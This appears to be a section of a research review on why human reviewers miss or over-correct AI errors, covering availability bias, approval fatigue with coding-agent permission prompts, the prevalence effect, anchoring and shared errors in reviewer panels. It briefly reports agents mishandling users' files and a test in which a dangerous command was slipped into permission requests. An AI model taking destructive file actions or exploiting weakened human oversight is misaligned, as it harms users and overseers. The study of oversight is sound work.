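If reviewers remember AI errors the same way, their estimates will roughly track the real error rate but run somewhat high when errors are rare. A reviewer who estimates a 2% error rate at 4% may be showing this general tendency rather than reacting to a memorable failure.

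### Ease of recall and the number of examples

The letter experiment can't show whether people rely on how easily examples come to mind or on how many they retrieve, because the two usually go together. In 1991, Schwarz and colleagues separated them by asking people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, and then rate their own assertiveness. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six, even though they had more evidence of being assertive. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people had taken the difficulty of finding twelve examples as a sign that they were not very assertive.

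This result has not held up in replications. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated the experiment with 661 people and found no effect on assertiveness ratings, nor did they find an effect on eyewitnesses' confidence in three further studies. In three of the four studies, people found it harder to produce more examples, as intended, but the difficulty did not change their judgements. An earlier replication with a nationally representative sample of 1,323 people also failed.

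Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalysed a meta-analysis that had reported a moderate effect of ease of recall on judgement. When larger studies counted for more, the estimate corrected for publication bias fell to almost zero. In a new set of 128 published tests, 83% were statistically significant, but the article estimated that only about 8% of such tests would be significant if researchers published everything. It noted stronger evidence in a few papers, including one on how expensive a shop seems. It suggested that ease of recall may matter more where people have little settled knowledge, and less for something as stable as their view of their own personality. Reviewers probably have little settled knowledge of a new system's error rate, so the failed replications do not rule out an effect there.

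If Schwarz and colleagues were right, asking reviewers to list a dozen past failures before a shift could backfire, because the difficulty of recalling twelve would make failures seem rare. The replications give little reason to expect this.

### One failure or sixty good outputs

Suppose a reviewer checks AI-written contract summaries, 2% of which contain a serious error. One summary invented a termination clause, and the client nearly signed the contract because of it. If the reviewer remembers that case whenever a new summary arrives, the error rate may feel like 20%. Another reviewer of the same system has seen nothing go wrong for months and assumes a rate of 0.2%.

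Reviewers' assumptions about the error rate change how they read the same evidence. Suppose an odd phrase is four times as common in wrong summaries as in right ones, and an apparent mismatch with the contract is 40 times as common. By Bayes' rule, the odd phrase multiplies the reviewer's initial odds that the summary is wrong by four, and the mismatch multiplies them by 40.

| Assumed error rate | After an odd phrase | After an apparent mismatch |
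|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 7% |
| 2% (true) | 7.5% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 91% |

The first reviewer thinks an odd phrase means a 50% chance of error, when the true chance is 7.5%, and so will make many needless corrections. The second thinks an apparent mismatch has a 7% chance of being a real error, when the true chance is 45%, and so will miss visible errors.

The second reviewer's mistake is easy to make even with a perfect memory. If each output has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of 60 correct outputs in a row is

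0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30

About three in ten reviewers would therefore see no errors in their first 60 outputs. About a third would see two or more, which suggests a rate of at least 3.3%. Reviewers of the same system can disagree about its reliability just because they saw different samples.

To find how high the error rate could be after 60 correct outputs, one can look for the rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

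(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.9%

A common shortcut for estimating the highest error rate compatible with a run of clean outputs is to divide 3 by the number of outputs. For 60 outputs, this gives 5%, more than twice the true rate. Ruling out a rate of 2% by the same standard would take about 150 clean outputs.

This assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the true error rate is 2%, a reviewer who misses half the errors has a 55% chance of noticing none in 60 outputs. For that reviewer, the upper limit rises to nearly 10%. Missed errors also make the system look better, which may lead the reviewer to check less and so miss more errors.

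A run of 60 outputs with no errors is still evidence about the error rate. Adding one to the errors and two to the total gives an estimate of 1 in 62, or 1.6%, which is close to the true rate here. A reviewer would show availability bias by treating the rate as practically zero because no failure comes to mind.

### Reliance after seeing an AI fail

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a review of AI in breast imaging by Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), describes 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues on how errors can put people off an algorithm. People who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes then preferred human forecasters, although such algorithms often forecast better than people. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. According to the review, later work by Dietvorst and Bharti found that people give too much weight to early errors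 and too little to later improvements in accuracy.

In a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, participants checked whether cooks had followed kitchen rules, using an AI that recognised activities in cooking videos. The researchers varied the order in which participants saw the AI's successes and failures. Participants who saw its strengths first relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underrated it. Neither result fits availability particularly well, because the latest cases should be the easiest to recall, but the earliest ones had the lasting influence. The researchers attributed this influence to anchoring on a first impression.

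Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured reliance by how much people bid to use an AI tool. They first showed 577 American adults ten of the tool's attempts to draw diagrams from written prompts. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The rules made it best to bid what the chance was worth to them.

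Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. A person who cared only about the average payoff and expected the tool to succeed as often as before would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Bids should have fallen by 20 cents between one error and five, but they fell by 6. By this standard, people responded too little to the errors, although they were pessimistic about a tool that had succeeded nine times out of ten. The standard is rough, because participants wrote the new prompts themselves and may have doubted their own skill or disliked the risk of losing money.

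Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to do more damage, because they are more surprising. Availability suggests the same, since people tend to remember surprises. Average bids were $0.23 after errors on easy tasks and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, not a significant difference. The experiment had enough participants to detect a gap of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller one. The experiment was also a weak test of availability, because participants saw a summary of the results, including the percentage of errors, before they bid, so they did not need to rely on memory.

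Two other recent experiments examined trust after a human expert's error. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser, who in some cases overlooked an invalid course. Every participant finished with a valid schedule, but the error still lowered trust in the adviser. Where an AI had helped to correct the error, trust in the AI did not rise. In a medical follow-up, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine being the patient in an ultrasound scan. Errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert that were collected in both experiments, even though someone had corrected the errors.

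Reviewers may likewise hold a failure against an AI even if somebody caught it in time. This is only an analogy, because the AI made no mistakes in either experiment. Each participant also saw only one session, so a single error was a large share of their evidence. Marking the expert down was a sensible response, and the results can be explained without a bias.

### Approving an agent's actions, one after another

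Coding agents provide the best data on long runs of good outputs. Many ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, so a user may answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

That figure alone is weak evidence of the quality of review. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9%. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they do not agree to everything it proposes.

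A controlled study described in the same post measured missed errors directly. Its 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment made for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Availability would predict this decline, because by then the testers had seen a long run of harmless requests. But fatigue or a habit of clicking would produce the same decline. Testers who click without reading may also be more likely than careful ones to reach 50 requests, in which case part of the decline reflects which testers remained. And since 83% approved the command even early on, the run of harmless requests within the session can explain only a small part of the misses.

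The testers had no project of their own to protect, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it published the study to justify replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 64% of whom said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents and 43% among those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This runs against a simple availability account, in which remembered failures make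 people more careful.

Knowing of incidents probably does not cause careless approval. Heavy users hear of more incidents and also face more requests, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for this. The question also covered practices such as leaving passwords in generated code, which are less memorable than a deleted database. Still, most of the developers were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets and unsafe commands, so a vivid sense of danger does not reliably lead to closer checking.

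### Fatigue and sensible economy

Developers and researchers usually attribute routine approval to fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes people who stop paying close attention after clicking "approve" many times. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. In both accounts, users might estimate the risk quite accurately and approve anyway.

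Some requests are also impossible to judge as written. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents mishandling users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, permission to run a setup script covers whatever the script contains. A better estimate of the error rate would not have helped the users in those 31 cases see the problem.

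Checking less can also be the right decision. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, gives an example in which an AI reviewer checks drafts against company accounts. Each lookup takes 3 minutes, a complete check takes nine lookups, and an error that gets through wastes 10 hours. The complete check takes 27 minutes and saves 600 if the draft is wrong, so it saves time overall only when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts are wrong. The AI reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common, although not in the pattern the theory predicted. The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but the arithmetic applies to anyone whose checks take time.

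With these costs, a human reviewer who has seen 60 clean outputs would be right to skip the complete check, based on a best estimate of 1.6% for the error rate. But the true rate could still be slightly above the 4.5% limit, so the decision could be wrong. A reviewer who then stops checking altogether will not find out, and will not notice if the system gets worse. Occasional full checks, or known mistakes planted among the outputs, would continue to provide some evidence.

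### Why people miss rare errors

Even a reviewer who knows the exact error rate may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists found this in visual search, where people look for targets in images, and call it the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found it among people labelling data. As targets became more common, labellers missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms. In one of its experiments, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items contained one.

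Part of this effect follows from trying to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose a reviewer gives every output a suspicion score and rejects everything above a cut-off, chosen to minimize the total number of wrong verdicts. Scores for right and wrong outputs each follow a bell curve, and the wrong outputs average two standard deviations higher. The best cut-off rises as errors become rarer, because there are more right outputs to reject by mistake. The table shows what an ideal reviewer would do, assuming that every caught error is fixed correctly and every needless correction spoils a right output.

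| Outputs that are wrong | Errors missed | Right outputs needlessly corrected | Outputs wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 54% | 1.8% | 7.0% |
| 2% | 83% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

At an error rate of 2%, this reviewer misses five errors in six without forgetting, tiring or misjudging anything, and review barely improves on the AI alone. This policy is wrong only if a missed error does more harm than a needless correction. If it does 49 times as much harm, the best cut-off at 2% is the same as in the first row, and the reviewer should miss only 16% of errors and accept many more false alarms. The ratio seems likely to be higher than 49 when the missed error is a command that deletes a company's database.

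The prevalence effect and availability therefore need different remedies. Displaying the true error rate should help a reviewer who has underestimated it because no failures come to mind. It would not help the reviewer in the table, who already knows the rate and needs to be told how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

### How little research tests availability in AI review

None of the AI studies described here varied how easily reviewers could recall an AI's errors while keeping the number of errors fixed. Research on AI mistakes tends to measure behaviour instead. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), for instance, groups the studies it reviews by whether they looked at scepticism, verification or reliance, and any of these could change for several reasons.

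Medical researchers have long written about availability, but its application to AI rests heavily on examples. Conti and colleagues list availability among the biases for which they consider AI's influence evidence-based, and illustrate it with an invented case in which a radiologist who has recently seen several aggressive cancers in young patients overestimates the risk for a 30-year-old with vague symptoms and no risk factors. The vivid memories in this case are of patients, and they present AI as a possible corrective because it draws on statistics. This differs from the claim that one memorable AI failure makes a radiologist reject the AI's good advice.

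Conti and colleagues' closest parallel to the reviewer with the invented clause is regret bias. A radiologist who once missed an early cancer starts recommending biopsies for harmless-looking findings, for fear of repeating the mistake. They list this among the biases for which AI's influence is theoretical, and say the evidence for that group is extrapolated from wider research on bias, AI-assisted decisions and radiology. A reviewer can also know that errors are rare and still dread the next one, so regret is an alternative explanation to availability.

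An experiment could separate availability from regret by showing two groups of reviewers the same number of AI errors, equally serious and equally easy to detect, but making one group's errors bizarre and the other's dull. The researchers would later ask both groups how often the AI had been wrong and have them review new outputs. If the group that saw bizarre errors gave higher estimates and made more needless corrections, and these differences disappeared once everyone saw the true count, availability would be the likely cause. If that group made more needless corrections despite estimating accurately, regret would be more plausible.

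Reviewers may miss an error after a long run of good outputs because they are tired or because they have come to think errors are rare. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly place an error after 10 outputs or after 100, and give half of the reviewers a rest just before it. A rest should restore performance if the reviewers were tired, but it would not change what they had learned about the system. Asking reviewers to estimate the error rate at the same point would show whether those who missed the error had come to think errors were rarer than their experience justified.

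## What makes a reviewer more or less likely to miss errors

Whether a reviewer catches an error in an AI answer depends partly on the job, such as how much work it takes to reject an answer, and partly on the reviewer. Beck and colleagues studied both factors in their emissions experiment.

Each worker checked ten tables. The researchers used a factorial design, varying three conditions independently across eight groups, so that they could estimate the effect of each condition from the whole sample. Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. Half saw three right figures at the start and half saw three wrong ones, and only the seven later tables counted towards the results. Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. Before the task, 1,230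 of the 2,784 workers answered six questions about their attitude to AI and automation.

### The cost of rejecting an answer

Workers who had to supply the right value rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also made fewer needless corrections. Survey researchers have long found that people give an answer less often when it leads to extra questions. The workers may likewise have accepted some figures to avoid having to correct them.

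The abstract of the final version, which Beck and colleagues published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, mentions the missed errors but not the drop in needless corrections. Overall, workers judged 68% of the figures correctly with the requirement and 66% without it (p = 0.028), or about one more correct verdict for every seven workers. The 2025 preprint also calls accuracy "unchanged", but that description comes from a regression that adjusts for the workers' characteristics and for how long they took.

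The adjustment for time probably explains part of the discrepancy. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, a doctoral thesis with an earlier version of the study, Beck (2025) notes that workers spent longer when they had to supply values, and slower workers tended to be more accurate. Comparing workers who took equally long leaves out any benefit of the extra time, so the simple comparison between randomly assigned groups is the better guide to the requirement's overall effect, which was a small gain in accuracy at best.

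Saving effort may not be the only reason for the change. A worker who vaguely suspects that 533 is wrong has to enter a better figure, and may drop the objection if they can't find one in the table. This would prevent some needless corrections along with some justified ones. In the thesis's separate estimates for workers who had no bonus and saw three correct figures first, the requirement cut the odds of a needless correction by about 21% and raised the odds of a missed error by 11% (95% confidence interval −8% to 34%).

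Which change matters more depends on the AI's error rate. At 5%, there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one. If a needless correction and a missed error do equal harm, reducing needless corrections by one percentage point makes up for missing 19 percentage points more of the errors. Asking reviewers for the right answer would then be easy to defend, but it would be much harder to justify for a coding agent's permission requests, where a single missed error could destroy a database.

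### First impressions, pay and haste

Whether the first three figures were right or wrong made no measurable difference to workers' later verdicts. This is surprising if workers noticed the errors. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of errors and two to the total, a worker who had caught three errors in three figures should have expected 80% of the rest to be wrong, while one who had seen three right figures should have expected 20%.

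But nobody told the workers whether the early figures were right, so wrong figures could lower their opinion of the AI only if they spotted the errors. Expectations also matter little when the table shows whether a figure is right. This may be why the result differs from that of the cooking-video experiment, in which people who saw the AI's strengths first came to rely on it too much. Ten tables may also have been too few to show the effect of an early impression.

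The bonus did not improve accuracy either. Only one worker in ten received it, so it was worth an average of 7.5 pence, or about 4% of the basic pay, and we can learn little from the experiment about larger rewards. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that incentives left anchoring unchanged among 1,968 people. Money also can't help workers recognise an error if they have misunderstood the rule it breaks.

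Haste was more closely related to missed errors. In the thesis's regression, the second-fastest quarter of workers had 42% lower odds of missing an error than the fastest quarter, and the two slowest quarters did only slightly better than the second-fastest. Workers chose their own speed, so carelessness may explain both the haste and the missed errors. Still, the pattern suggests that the main problem was a minority who rushed, and that slowing everyone else down would achieve little. In the pathology experiment, where researchers imposed a time limit, participants gave more weight to the AI's estimates under time pressure.

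### Errors the workers could not recognise

The catch rates by type of error help to separate bias from a lack of knowledge. They ranged from 82% for altered digits to 31% for errors that workers had to understand the rules to catch. If most workers had accepted whatever the AI gave them, they would have missed the altered digits too, so most of them evidently compared the figure with the table.

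Nearly four in five workers rejected a figure that was right, which is even harder to attribute to deference, since they would have been correct had they accepted it without looking. On the rule-based error, most workers accepted a figure that was wrong. A general pull towards the AI's answer would have made workers more likely to accept both figures, whereas workers who do not understand the rules can wrongly accept a figure or wrongly reject one.

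A rough calculation shows how much each cause might contribute. Suppose the four wrong figures included one of each type: an altered digit, a wrong year, a wrong scope and a broken rule. Workers would miss these 18%, 23%, 23% and 69% of the time, for an average of 1.33 missed errors per worker. If inattention and deference caused workers to miss about 21% of errors of every type, they would account for 0.84 of the 1.33. The remaining 0.49, a little over a third, would come from not understanding the rules.

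That split is uncertain, because a worker who doesn't understand a rule may be especially inclined to trust the AI. Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted figures without AI suggestions, so we can't tell whether the AI's answer made the hard tables harder. But the results do not support treating every missed error as a failure of attention, since a reviewer who misreads the rules will keep missing the same kind of error even when reminded to concentrate.

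### Attitudes towards AI

Workers with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors than sceptical ones and were less accurate overall. The sceptics rejected more figures, including more correct ones. Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic characteristics. The thesis's regression table does not support this, since working speed and one difference between ethnic groups have larger coefficients. The later analysis divides attitudes into four levels instead of two, which may increase the contrast between the extremes.

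The researchers measured attitudes but could not assign them, so scepticism itself may not have caused the better results. Sceptical workers may have been more careful in general or understood the tables better. The regression adjusts for age, sex, ethnicity and speed, but not for care or understanding.

Even if scepticism was the cause, its value depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. The table shows the rates that the thesis's coefficients imply for its baseline group of workers, split at the median attitude score. The last two rows apply those rates to the experiment's mix and to a more accurate AI, assuming that reviewers correct every error they catch and replace every right figure they reject with a wrong one.

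| | More sceptical workers | More favourable workers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 32% | 39% |
| Right figures needlessly corrected | 37% | 35% |
| Figures wrong after review, if the AI errs 57% of the time | 34% | 37% |
| Figures wrong after review, if the AI errs 5% of the time | 37% | 35% |

The sceptics do better only when the AI is wrong more than about 27% of the time, unless a missed error does more harm than a needless correction. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, both groups would make the figures far worse. The needless corrections came mostly from the one table that 79% of workers misjudged, so the exact rates would not apply to other work. The comparison still shows why an organisation should be wary of choosing sceptics based on an experiment in which most answers were wrong.

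### What experience protects against

Understanding the rules helps a reviewer, but long experience in a field does not always reduce the influence of a number on the screen. In a 1987 experiment, Northcraft and Neale gave students and estate agents different listing prices for the same house, then had them tour it and estimate its value. Requarth (2026) recounts in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that the agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listing price influenced them as much as it did the students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

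A later study, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, reports an anchoring index of 67% for agents. The index is the gap between the estimates of people shown high and low anchors, divided by the gap between the anchors. At 67%, raising the listing price by 30,000 would raise the agents' estimates by about 20,000.

A genuine listing price is evidence of a house's value, because someone who knows the market usually chose it. Real estate agents who gave it some weight may therefore have been reasoning well, even though the researchers had manipulated it. It is more troubling that they denied using it. Like the analysts who seldom mentioned the coding agent when explaining their choices, they gave plausible reasons that left out something that had demonstrably influenced them. An organisation that asks experienced reviewers whether the AI swayed them will learn little from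 the answer.

In another experiment that Requarth describes, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and the result influenced the sentence. This is harder to defend, because dice carry no information about a crime. Legal training had not protected them even from an irrelevant number. However, random numbers have weak or no effects in much of the other research, so this result may not be typical.

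The radiology evidence on expertise is mixed. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers handled wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones. But Requarth cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six readers is a small sample, but the result is plausible because more accurate readers should give an aid less weight. The same aid can therefore help an average reader and harm an excellent one who relies on it equally.

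Experts can also rely on an AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but patient information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped. A radiologist who does this will count the same shadow on an image twice, once from looking at it and once from the AI, and become too confident when the AI agrees with them.

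Experience seems to help most when it lets reviewers reach a good answer on their own. An expert mammogram reader can often see that a suggestion is wrong, but an estate agent has no correct price to check against, and many values may seem plausible. This is an interpretation, because the studies differed in many ways besides the task, but it would fit the finding in *50 Years of Anchoring* that knowledge of the subject changed the effect of an anchor.

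Familiarity with AI is a different kind of expertise and may offer less protection against missing errors. In a study that Requarth describes, people answered law school admission questions with ChatGPT's help. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

### The same mistake with an AI or human label

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested the effect of knowing that a suggested mark came from an AI by giving the same mark different labels. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student's work in their own subject, a list showing which of the student's five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The suggestion was either too harsh (four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8) or too lenient (one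 was right, so the fair mark was 2).

The teachers then gave their own mark. The researchers measured how far that mark was from the fair one, in either direction, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
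| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggestion was too harsh, the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%, and this smaller figure is also informative because random assignment had produced similar groups. On either figure, the suggestion itself may have mattered more than the label. Teachers who were told that a colleague had given the 5 still ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark, even though they had a list of the right answers. No group marked the work without a suggestion, so some of that gap may reflect the teachers' own ideas about grading.

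The result for lenient suggestions is too imprecise to show that there was no effect. The interval includes an increase as large as the one for harsh suggestions, as well as a bigger decrease. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between harsh and lenient suggestions when they analyse them together, but the separate estimates are only about 1.4 standard errors apart. The evidence that teachers deferred more to a harsh AI than to a harsh colleague is stronger than the evidence that they treated harsh and lenient AI marks differently.

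The effect did not vary significantly with teaching experience. It was clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who considered themselves good with technology, and small or absent among teachers outside each of these groups. The researchers warn that some of these differences could be due to chance. Older teachers have usually taught for longer, so it would be odd for age to matter but not experience.

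The teachers left more of a harsh AI mark in place even though they were generally sceptical of AI grading. When asked later whether they would be willing to let AI grade, they gave an average answer of −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5. The link between attitude and missed errors among the emissions workers is therefore less likely to hold for every task.

### Why a label can increase corrections as well as deference

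A label changes what a reviewer believes about the source, and those beliefs can favour either acceptance or rejection. Suppose a teacher thinks an essay deserves an 8, expects to be off by about one point, and then sees that it was given a 5. If the label says the 5 came from a colleague, and she thinks the colleague's marks are typically off by two points, she should give the 5 a weight of 0.2 and settle on 7.4. If the label says it came from an AI, and she believes the AI is as accurate as she is, the weight should be 0.5 and her mark 6.5. If she believes the AI is typically off by three points, the weight should be 0.1 and her mark 7.7.

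The AI label thus makes a reviewer correct the mark less if she believes the AI is better than her colleague, and more if she believes it is worse. In the experiment, reviewers could easily work out the fair mark from the list, so neither source deserved much weight. The extra deference to the AI therefore looks like a bias and not just a sensible use of advice.

Reviewers may also believe that an AI errs in a particular direction. If they expect it to grade strictly by fixed rules, they see a harsh mark as competent and a lenient one as a malfunction. Goulas and colleagues offer a similar explanation. When the mark was lenient, teachers rated the AI lower than a colleague on ability, fairness and three other qualities, and lower ratings were associated with stricter corrections. This pushed the AI group towards fairer marks, although the overall effect of the label was not significant.

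The researchers' explanation for the harsh case is less convincing. They attribute much of the extra deference to teachers thinking the grader was more able because it was labeled as AI, but they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their mark, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to justify that mark. The researchers treat this part of the analysis as suggestive.

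The experiment also can't show whether intervening more strongly against an AI is an improvement. Every suggested mark was wrong, so any change in the right direction counted in the teacher's favour. A teacher who distrusts the AI and changes all its marks would do well in this experiment but make many needless corrections to a mostly accurate system. Including right marks under both labels would show whether the label makes reviewers better at telling right marks from wrong ones or only more willing to change marks.

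### What an organisation can change

An organisation has the most direct control over how much work each verdict takes. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct those it rejects, so that nobody can save effort by accepting. This might bring back some of the needless corrections that requiring reviewers to supply the right value had prevented. An organisation could also ask for evidence with either verdict, for example by having the reviewer click on the cell that supports it. Accepting would then take about as much work as rejecting, and an objection would still need support. The experiment tested neither arrangement.

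Because reviewers caught few broken rules, organisations have reason to send such cases to people who know the rules. Ordinary workers can probably handle the rest, since reviewers caught altered digits at a high rate. But experts are scarce and expensive, and a job title or years of service may be a poor guide to who can catch a particular error. Giving candidates a few cases with known answers would test the relevant knowledge directly.

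Reviewers' attitudes toward AI are harder to change, and hiring people for their attitudes could backfire if the AI is accurate. Employers can easily raise pay, but the small bonus in the emissions experiment gives no reason to expect that this would help much. Limiting how many outputs a reviewer must process in an hour seems more promising, provided that it gets the people who rush to slow down.

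The organisation also chooses how to label the AI's output. If the label only says "According to the AI", reviewers have to guess how accurate the system is and which way it tends to err. A school that has compared the AI's marks with experts' marks could tell teachers how often the system marks similar work too low, and by how much. Teachers would then have a reason to correct a harsh mark, whether or not they like or trust machines.

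## How shared errors survive panels and enter training data

An organisation can have several people review each output and accept the majority verdict. If the reviewers make different mistakes, those who catch an error can outvote those who miss it. But if most of them miss the same error, the panel will accept the output.

The Marquis de Condorcet described the favourable case in 1785. If voters are right more often than not and vote independently, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. Suppose nine reviewers each miss 30% of an AI's errors, and one reviewer's misses reveal nothing about another's. The majority misses an error only when at least five of the nine do. The probability of that is the sum, for k from 5 to 9, of

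C(9, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers out of nine. It comes to about 0.099, so the panel misses 10% of the errors, a third as many as a single reviewer.

Now suppose that 20% of the errors fool every reviewer, perhaps because the AI's wrong answer looks convincing, and that each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 30% of all errors. The majority vote catches nearly all the other errors but none of the shared ones, so it misses about 20% of the total.

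| Reviewers | Majority misses, independent mistakes | Majority misses, 20% of errors fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 20.2% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 20.0% |

With shared errors, going from nine reviewers to 25 barely lowers the figure, and no number of reviewers can bring it below 20%. Dietrich and List (2004) proved a general version of this in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. As a jury whose members all have the same evidence grows, the probability of a correct majority verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Reviewers of the same document always share some evidence. Showing them all the same AI answer adds to it, and a wrong answer can mislead them all in the same direction.

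Adding reviewers can make the result worse if most individuals get a case wrong. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports one experiment in which individuals missed more than half of the rare targets and majority votes of seven missed even more. The participants had no AI suggestions, so the prevalence effect alone was enough to make their mistakes coincide.

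### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors in a panel of nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth:

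effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For these models, r was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. In the example with shared errors, r is 0.58, so the nine human reviewers are equivalent to 1.6 independent votes.

All nine models were wrong about the same 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member (71.8%) and far less than the 94% Kohli calculated for independent judges. However, the number of effective votes is only a rough guide to accuracy, because panels with the same correlations between pairs of voters can differ greatly in how often their majority is right (*Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, 2026).

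By the same formula, panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three datasets. These figures are probably too high, because the human majority defined the correct answer, so mistakes shared by most people were not counted. These people also worked without AI suggestions. Giving each reviewer a different model's answer may not keep their errors separate, because the three most strongly correlated pairs of models came from different developers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may share fewer errors.

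AI assistance can also make people's errors less alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which some participants had AI help for the first 15 of 30 cases and then worked alone. Individually they were right 87.7% of the time. Majority votes of three were right 93.2% of the time, and would have reached 95.8% if errors had been independent. In a group without that help, voting raised accuracy from 77.8% to 82.1%, when independent errors would have raised it to 87.4%. Voting therefore achieved about two thirds of the possible gain for people who had received help, and less than half for the others. Those who had help seem to have learned something from the AI that they could apply without it, which differs from everyone looking at the same answer while deciding.

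### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

Annotation projects often have no correct answers to check against, so they measure quality by how often annotators agree. The nine-reviewer example shows how this can mislead. If misses are independent, two reviewers give the same verdict on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the AI's wrong outputs. If 20% of the errors fool everyone, they give the same verdict on

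0.20 + 0.80 × (0.875² + 0.125²) = 82.5%

Agreement has risen by more than 24 points, although each reviewer misses as many errors as before and the majority misses twice as many. Unanimous verdicts are especially misleading. When reviewers miss errors independently, all nine agree on only 4% of the wrong outputs, and they are almost always right when they do. When they share errors, all nine agree on 44% of the wrong outputs, and in 45% of those cases they have all missed the error.

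Agreement may also rise for a good reason. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice made different people's choices converge, and attributed part of this to the information the advice contained. So when reviewers agree more after they start seeing AI answers, they could be converging on the truth or on the AI's mistakes.

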